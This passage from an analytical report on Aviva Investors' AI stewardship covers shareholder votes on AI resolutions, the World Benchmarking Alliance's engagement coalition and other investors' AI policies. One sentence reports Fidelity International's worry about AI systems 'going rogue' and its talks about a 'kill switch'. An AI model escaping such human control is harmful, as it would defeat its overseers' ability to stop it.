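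Comparing figures from different reviews can also exaggerate the fall. The 2025 review reported that the firm supported 46 per cent of social resolutions in the first half of that year, but the 2026 review gave 36 per cent for the same months. The 2025 review counted 138 resolutions and the 2026 review counted 168. Both percentages work out at just over 60 resolutions supported, so the later count seems to have added about 30 that the firm mostly did not support. On the 2026 review's figures, the number supported fell from about 61 to about 34.

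American rule changes have reduced the opportunities for such votes. A company that wanted to leave out a shareholder resolution used to ask the staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American markets regulator, to confirm that they would take no action against it. In November 2025 the commission changed this process and gave companies more freedom to decide for themselves what to leave out. In May 2025 Texas had introduced much higher ownership requirements for filing resolutions. Aviva Investors reported that shareholders still filed about as many resolutions as before, but that fewer reached a vote. At the meetings where it voted, in all countries, the number of shareholder resolutions put to a vote fell from 904 in the first half of 2025 to 649 in the first half of 2026.

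Investors can vote against directors without anyone filing a resolution, and some have used these votes against technology companies over social issues. CCLA, which manages money for British charities, said it would oppose the chair of an Amazon board committee over workers' rights, as Portfolio Adviser's *Investor pressure mounting on 'big tech' to address ethical risks* reported. San Francisco's pension fund may oppose directors over AI, but according to Majority Action, it will generally not vote on a company's oversight of AI until there has been a material incident, and if shareholders have suffered, it will first find out which directors were responsible.

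No comparable rule from Aviva Investors has come to light, though its 22-page Global Voting Policy is where one would normally appear. No vote by the firm against a director over AI has come to light either. Such a vote could easily have gone unnoticed among the tens of thousands the firm casts each year, especially since the yearly voting files on its policy page stop at 2017.

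## How did technology companies and other investors respond?

No technology company is known to have replied publicly to Aviva Investors. Boards do respond publicly to shareholder resolutions, usually by saying that the company already discloses enough. GeekWire (2025) reported that Amazon's board opposed every resolution in 2025 on those grounds. In 2026, shareholders asked Amazon, Alphabet and Meta how they would keep their climate commitments while AI increased their energy use. According to Insurance Journal, all three boards replied that they already made the relevant disclosures, and Meta and Alphabet declined to comment further.

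Outsiders rarely learn how companies respond to private engagement from investors. The best evidence is the World Benchmarking Alliance's *Plugging the AI transparency gap* (2025), a progress report on the Ethical AI coalition, which includes Aviva Investors. The alliance does not say which investor approached which company, so its figures indicate only how companies respond to this kind of pressure in general, not how any of them responded to Aviva Investors.

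### What companies told the coalition

Small groups of investors approached companies that the alliance already ranked, asked for a conversation and reported back. They began in 2022 with 44 companies, chosen mainly because they had no public AI principles. According to the alliance, 19 published some within a year and a half. From 2024 the investors approached more companies and asked more of them. By the end of November 2025, 52 of 76 companies had responded in some way, and 31 had agreed to a virtual meeting.

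The World Benchmarking Alliance counted any acknowledgement of the investors' approach as a response. It recorded separately whether a company had given feedback to the researchers who compile its ranking. The table shows both results for the seven technology holdings that CryptoPolitan named in June 2023, along with the dates of their AI principles as given in the alliance's 2023 report.

| Company | Responded to investors | Responded to researchers | AI principles |
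|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | Yes | 2016 |
| Alphabet | Yes | Yes | 2018 |
| Samsung | Yes | Yes | 2019 |
| Tencent | Yes | Yes | 2021 |
| TSMC | Yes | No | None by January 2026 |
| Nvidia | No | Yes | 2021 |
| MediaTek | Not listed | Not listed | Not listed |

Five of the seven companies responded to investors, but the alliance's commentary gives reasonable evidence of a real conversation with only three of them, Microsoft, Tencent and TSMC. Microsoft shared detailed information and gave investors access to its Chief Responsible AI Officer. Tencent was more responsive than most American platforms, and TSMC was more open than Nvidia. Alphabet apparently sent no more than a "cursory acknowledgment", and the alliance described it, along with Amazon, Apple and Meta, as avoiding dialogue. Samsung may not have engaged much either. The alliance wrote that Microsoft was the only one of the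 world's five largest technology companies to have actively engaged, and Samsung is one of the five by revenue.

Every company in the table that has AI principles had adopted them by 2021, before the coalition existed and well before Aviva Investors issued its warning. TSMC, which had the most obvious room to improve, talked to investors but still had no public AI principles in January 2026.

Some of the alliance's totals are inconsistent. Its table has 77 companies, not 76, and the 52 that responded and 25 that did not also add up to 77. In the text, 19 companies dealt only with the researchers and 17 only with the investors, but the table lists 16 and 18. The ride-hailing company Grab is listed as "unresponsive or uninterested" in one place and as responsive in another. The overall response rate is about two-thirds on either count, but these discrepancies suggest that nobody checked the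 individual entries very carefully.

Sixteen of 20 hardware and chip companies responded to the investors, as did 15 of 20 telecoms operators, but only 10 of 17 software companies. One chip company argued that its job was to make efficient, reliable hardware for the people who write the algorithms, and that an ethical commitment on AI was not its business. Aviva Investors would have met the same argument if it raised surveillance with its chipmakers. Nintendo had no AI policy but talked constructively to the investors, and it has publicly been cautious about using generative AI in its games.

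The largest companies were the hardest for investors to reach. Companies that dealt only with the alliance's researchers had, on average, twice the revenue of those that dealt only with investors, although a few giants account for most of the difference. Shareholders surprisingly did worse than a non-profit organisation, possibly because its researchers publish a ranking whether or not a company cooperates, so a company that stays silent risks a lower score, while one that ignores an investor's letter usually loses nothing.

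### Did the pressure produce the disclosures?

The World Benchmarking Alliance has become more careful about claiming credit. In 2023 it wrote that the investors had "helped push" 14 companies to announce principles. *Stakeholders can influence company behaviour*, also from the alliance, makes the weaker claim that progress came at the same time as the engagement. By 2025 the alliance was describing a "clear and consistent correlation".

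The timing is consistent with the campaign having influenced companies. Of 100 companies that the alliance has assessed since 2020, 14 had public AI principles that year and 15 in 2021. By early 2023, about a year after the coalition began to form, 30 had them. But OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022, the European Parliament agreed its position on the AI Act in June 2023, and China introduced rules for generative AI the same year. Any of these could also have led a company to publish principles. The alliance was also assessing its own campaign, and it had no control group of similar companies that the investors had not pressed.

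The figure of 19 new sets of principles is also questionable. In its 2023 report, the alliance reached 19 by adding 14 companies from its original ranking to five it had only just begun to assess: Capgemini, HPE, Juniper Networks, NXP and Panasonic. Investors had approached 44 companies, all from the original ranking, so those five could not have been among them. The alliance's own table also dates the principles of four of the five to 2021, before the coalition existed. The 2025 report covers a longer period, so its 19 may be a fresh count, but the alliance does not list the companies.

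The alliance's two reports allow a rough comparison. Of the 200 companies in the ranking, 165 had no principles dated before 2022. The investors' list, as published in 2025, includes 58 of these. Eleven of the 58 (19 per cent) adopted principles in 2022 or 2023, compared with six of the 107 companies not on the list (6 per cent). This large gap favours the coalition, but the investors had picked well-known companies, which regulators, journalists and campaigners were also watching. Some of the 2022 principles must also predate the coalition's launch in September. Three of the 11 companies (eBay, SoftBank and Twilio) never responded to the investors, according to the 2025 table, although SoftBank had taken part in the coalition's launch.

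Some companies privately told the coalition that its pressure had prompted or sped up their disclosures, which is the most direct evidence of its influence. The alliance does not name these companies or say how many there were, and companies have some reason to flatter their shareholders. Still, publishing principles takes little effort, and a letter from several large investors could plausibly lead a company to do so a year earlier than planned. The pressure probably hastened disclosure at some companies, but the evidence does not show that it did so at as many as 19.

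The 2025 figures also count against a large effect from investors. *Tech sector progress on AI accountability threatens to stall*, the World Benchmarking Alliance's January 2026 results, found that only nine companies had published AI principles for the first time in 2025, compared with 19 in 2024. The coalition had nearly doubled its number of investors since 2023, while politicians in America and Europe were loosening rules or proposing to. If investors had been the main cause, one would expect the number of companies to rise, though those still without principles may be the most stubborn. Only four of the nine had responded to the coalition. Of the other five, Analog Devices and MTN had ignored it, and Digital Realty Trust, e& and Kyocera were not on its list.

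By January 2026, 77 of the 200 companies had public AI principles. Only 41 included respect for human rights in them, and 24 explained how they governed AI internally. None showed that it carried out comprehensive human rights impact assessments of its AI systems. The alliance credited a few companies with AI-focused assessments in 2023 but has since tightened its criteria, so the fall to zero does not mean that companies stopped doing them.

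The best example of shareholders getting something more substantial than principles is Microsoft's assessment of technology that it licenses to law enforcement agencies. A group of shareholders had complained that government agencies were using Microsoft's products to abuse people's rights, particularly those of Black and Indigenous people. Microsoft agreed to an independent study by the law firm Foley Hoag and published the findings. The complaint was about specific customers, which made it harder to satisfy with general language than a request for a policy.

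### How other shareholders voted

Support for AI resolutions has fallen sharply since 2024. At Alphabet, Amazon and Meta, it averaged 21.4 per cent in 2024, 9.8 per cent in 2025 and 7.6 per cent in 2026, according to Glass Lewis' *A Look at 2026 Big Tech Shareholder Proposals* (2026). Across the whole American market, average support was 7.8 per cent in the first half of 2026, down from 10.4 per cent a year earlier, according to *2026 U.S. Proxy Season in Focus* by the voting adviser ISS (Mishra, 2026). Shareholders had filed 18 AI resolutions, of which 13 reached a vote.

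These totals include founders' votes. Portfolio Adviser reported that, on Morningstar's adjusted figures, AI resolutions averaged 30 per cent support in the year to June 2024, against 16 per cent for environmental and social resolutions in general. In 2025, eight of 18 AI resolutions still won more than 20 per cent of independent votes, and five won more than 30 per cent, according to Majority Action. Founders' votes can't explain the decline, though, because they distorted the earlier results in the same way.

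In 2024, AI resolutions attracted more support than those on other causes, but by 2026 they were doing worse than environmental and social resolutions as a whole, which averaged 9.7 per cent support. Excluding resolutions from opponents of ESG, which attract very little support, the average was 15.2 per cent, slightly higher than the year before.

Support for environmental and social resolutions has fallen since the early 2020s. Mishra suggests this is because resolutions have become more prescriptive, companies disclose more, and some investors fear a political backlash. The results on AI fit the first explanation best. In 2026 a request that Amazon report on how AI and data centres would affect its climate targets won 18.4 per cent of the vote. A proposal to make Alphabet's audit committee responsible for AI won 3.7 per cent, and one for an AI advisory council at Amazon focused on workers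 won 0.001 per cent. Glass Lewis concluded that investors were reluctant to override a board unless the resolution identified a clear problem and offered a sensible remedy. It also thought some investors might worry about overloading audit committees.

Aviva Investors had usually backed AI resolutions, so it was voting with a shrinking minority. Savers may be keener on such resolutions than the fund managers who invest their money. FF News' *Shareholders Of Tech Giants Fail To Address Pension Savers’ Concerns Surrounding AI* reported surveys by PensionBee, a British pension provider, in April 2024. About 45 per cent of its customers supported a resolution for an AI committee on Amazon's board, but the resolution won 10 per cent of the actual vote. However, savers risk nothing by answering a survey, and few of them are likely to have read the board's case against the resolution.

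### What other investors ask for

Some large investors have published standards for AI that are more detailed than Aviva Investors' warning. Norges Bank Investment Management, which runs Norway's oil fund, set out its expectations in August 2023, two months after the warning. Tangen and Smith Ihenacho wrote in *Responsible artificial intelligence* that AI was likely to bring "severe and uncharted risks" as well as great opportunities. According to Morrison (2023) in *Norges Bank Articulates Responsible AI Expectations*, the fund wants companies to have boards with the expertise to oversee AI, to be able to explain their systems, and to have robust risk management.

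L&G, one of Britain's largest asset managers, asks companies to name a board member or committee accountable for AI, and to educate the board about AI risks at least once a year. Both L&G and the Norwegian fund expect the most from companies that make AI systems, and want independent audits and a way for people harmed by a system to seek redress. Railpen's policy is closest to Aviva Investors' warning, because it covers job losses as well as discrimination and privacy. Railpen will also consider backing resolutions about AI's effects on workers, like the one at Chipotle that Aviva Investors opposed.

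Aviva Investors threatened more than these investors did, but was less clear about what it wanted. A director could check a company against the Norwegian or L&G document, but not against the June 2023 warning. The coalition's demands supply some of the missing detail, though they include little about jobs.

Job losses are difficult to cover in any standard because companies may not know how many jobs they will cut. BNP Paribas Asset Management asked the companies it invests in how many jobs they might cut because of tools like ChatGPT. Its analyst Crystal Geng told Naik and Kishan (2023), in *ESG fund managers who bet big on tech are worried about blowback*, that none had given her "a useful number". Without a forecast, an investor can hardly tell whether a company is keeping a promise to retrain people. Fidelity International, one of the coalition's leaders, was worried about AI systems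 going rogue and was talking to developers about a "kill switch".

Majority Action found that none of the 25 largest American asset managers mentions AI in its voting policy, and nor do any of the country's 25 largest public pension funds. The group blames narrow readings of investors' legal duties to clients, political attacks on ESG and the lack of federal rules on AI. Managers can still vote for AI resolutions without a policy, but boards have little reason to expect much opposition from shareholders. Support for directors averaged 95.3 per cent in the year to June 2025, slightly more than the year before, according to Georgeson's *2025 investor voting report*. JP Morgan and Wells Fargo have announced that they will replace outside voting advisers with their own AI systems.

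Some American pension funds raise AI with companies in private. The Californian teachers' fund, CalSTRS, spoke to executives at 18 companies in 2025 about AI's effects on workers in industries such as retail, restaurants and healthcare.

### Escalation or more dialogue

Many funds must track an index, so they hold the big technology companies whatever those companies do. Some managers conclude that they can only keep talking to the companies, an argument that relies on OECD guidance accepting that some investments may be "crucial" to a diversified portfolio. Pachoud and Grova rejected this argument in a 2026 comment piece, *Index investors can't shirk responsibility on big tech, AI and human rights*. They argued that the UN's principles on business and human rights require an investor in that position to press harder. They said it should state its expectations publicly, work with other investors,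 vote against management, file resolutions and, if these fail, turn to regulators or the courts. If severe harm continues, they said, it should reconsider the mandate that obliges it to hold the shares.

Their strongest point is that people design mandates and can change them. Norway shows how hard this is. Its finance minister feared that the oil fund's Ethics Council was about to scrutinise the fund's large technology holdings, and argued that selling holdings that large would threaten returns and the fund's index-tracking model. Norway has suspended its rules on excluding companies while it revises them. A private manager faces a similar problem, since clients who dislike a new mandate can move their money to a cheaper fund that still owns the whole market.

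Pachoud and Grova recommend every step that Aviva Investors threatened in 2023 except selling, which they keep as a last resort. By their standard, an investor that a company has ignored for years should already have done more than support other shareholders' resolutions. AXA IM, for example, said before Meta's 2023 AGM that it would vote against both Zuckerberg and the chair of the board's privacy committee.

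However, escalation has a poor record at the companies that most need it. Trillium Asset Management, an American firm, tried to talk to Alphabet about AI and got nowhere, so in December 2023 it filed a resolution to give the audit committee formal oversight of AI, according to Sustainable Investor's *AUM in Action*. A similar proposal in 2026 won 3.7 per cent of the vote, and a result that low may leave a board more comfortable than before.

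Supporters of dialogue can point to the access investors gained at Microsoft, and to companies such as the German software firm SAP, which told investors that it had put about 1,500 AI projects through ethics reviews and turned some down. Federated Hermes, an asset manager, has shifted its effort from the giants to small and medium-sized software companies, where it can reach the managers and where, it argues, developers decide how people will use AI. This is a sensible use of limited influence, but it leaves other investors to engage with Alphabet, Amazon and Meta.

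The coalition has moved closer to its critics' position. PRI gave it a human-rights award in 2025 for its engagement work, but that December the alliance concluded that engagement had to go further. It recommended formal talks with boards, shareholder resolutions and naming companies that don't respond, and it began naming them by publishing its company-by-company table. It also advised investors and campaigners to work in parallel without necessarily coordinating, because open cooperation could backfire where regulators are hostile to collective pressure.
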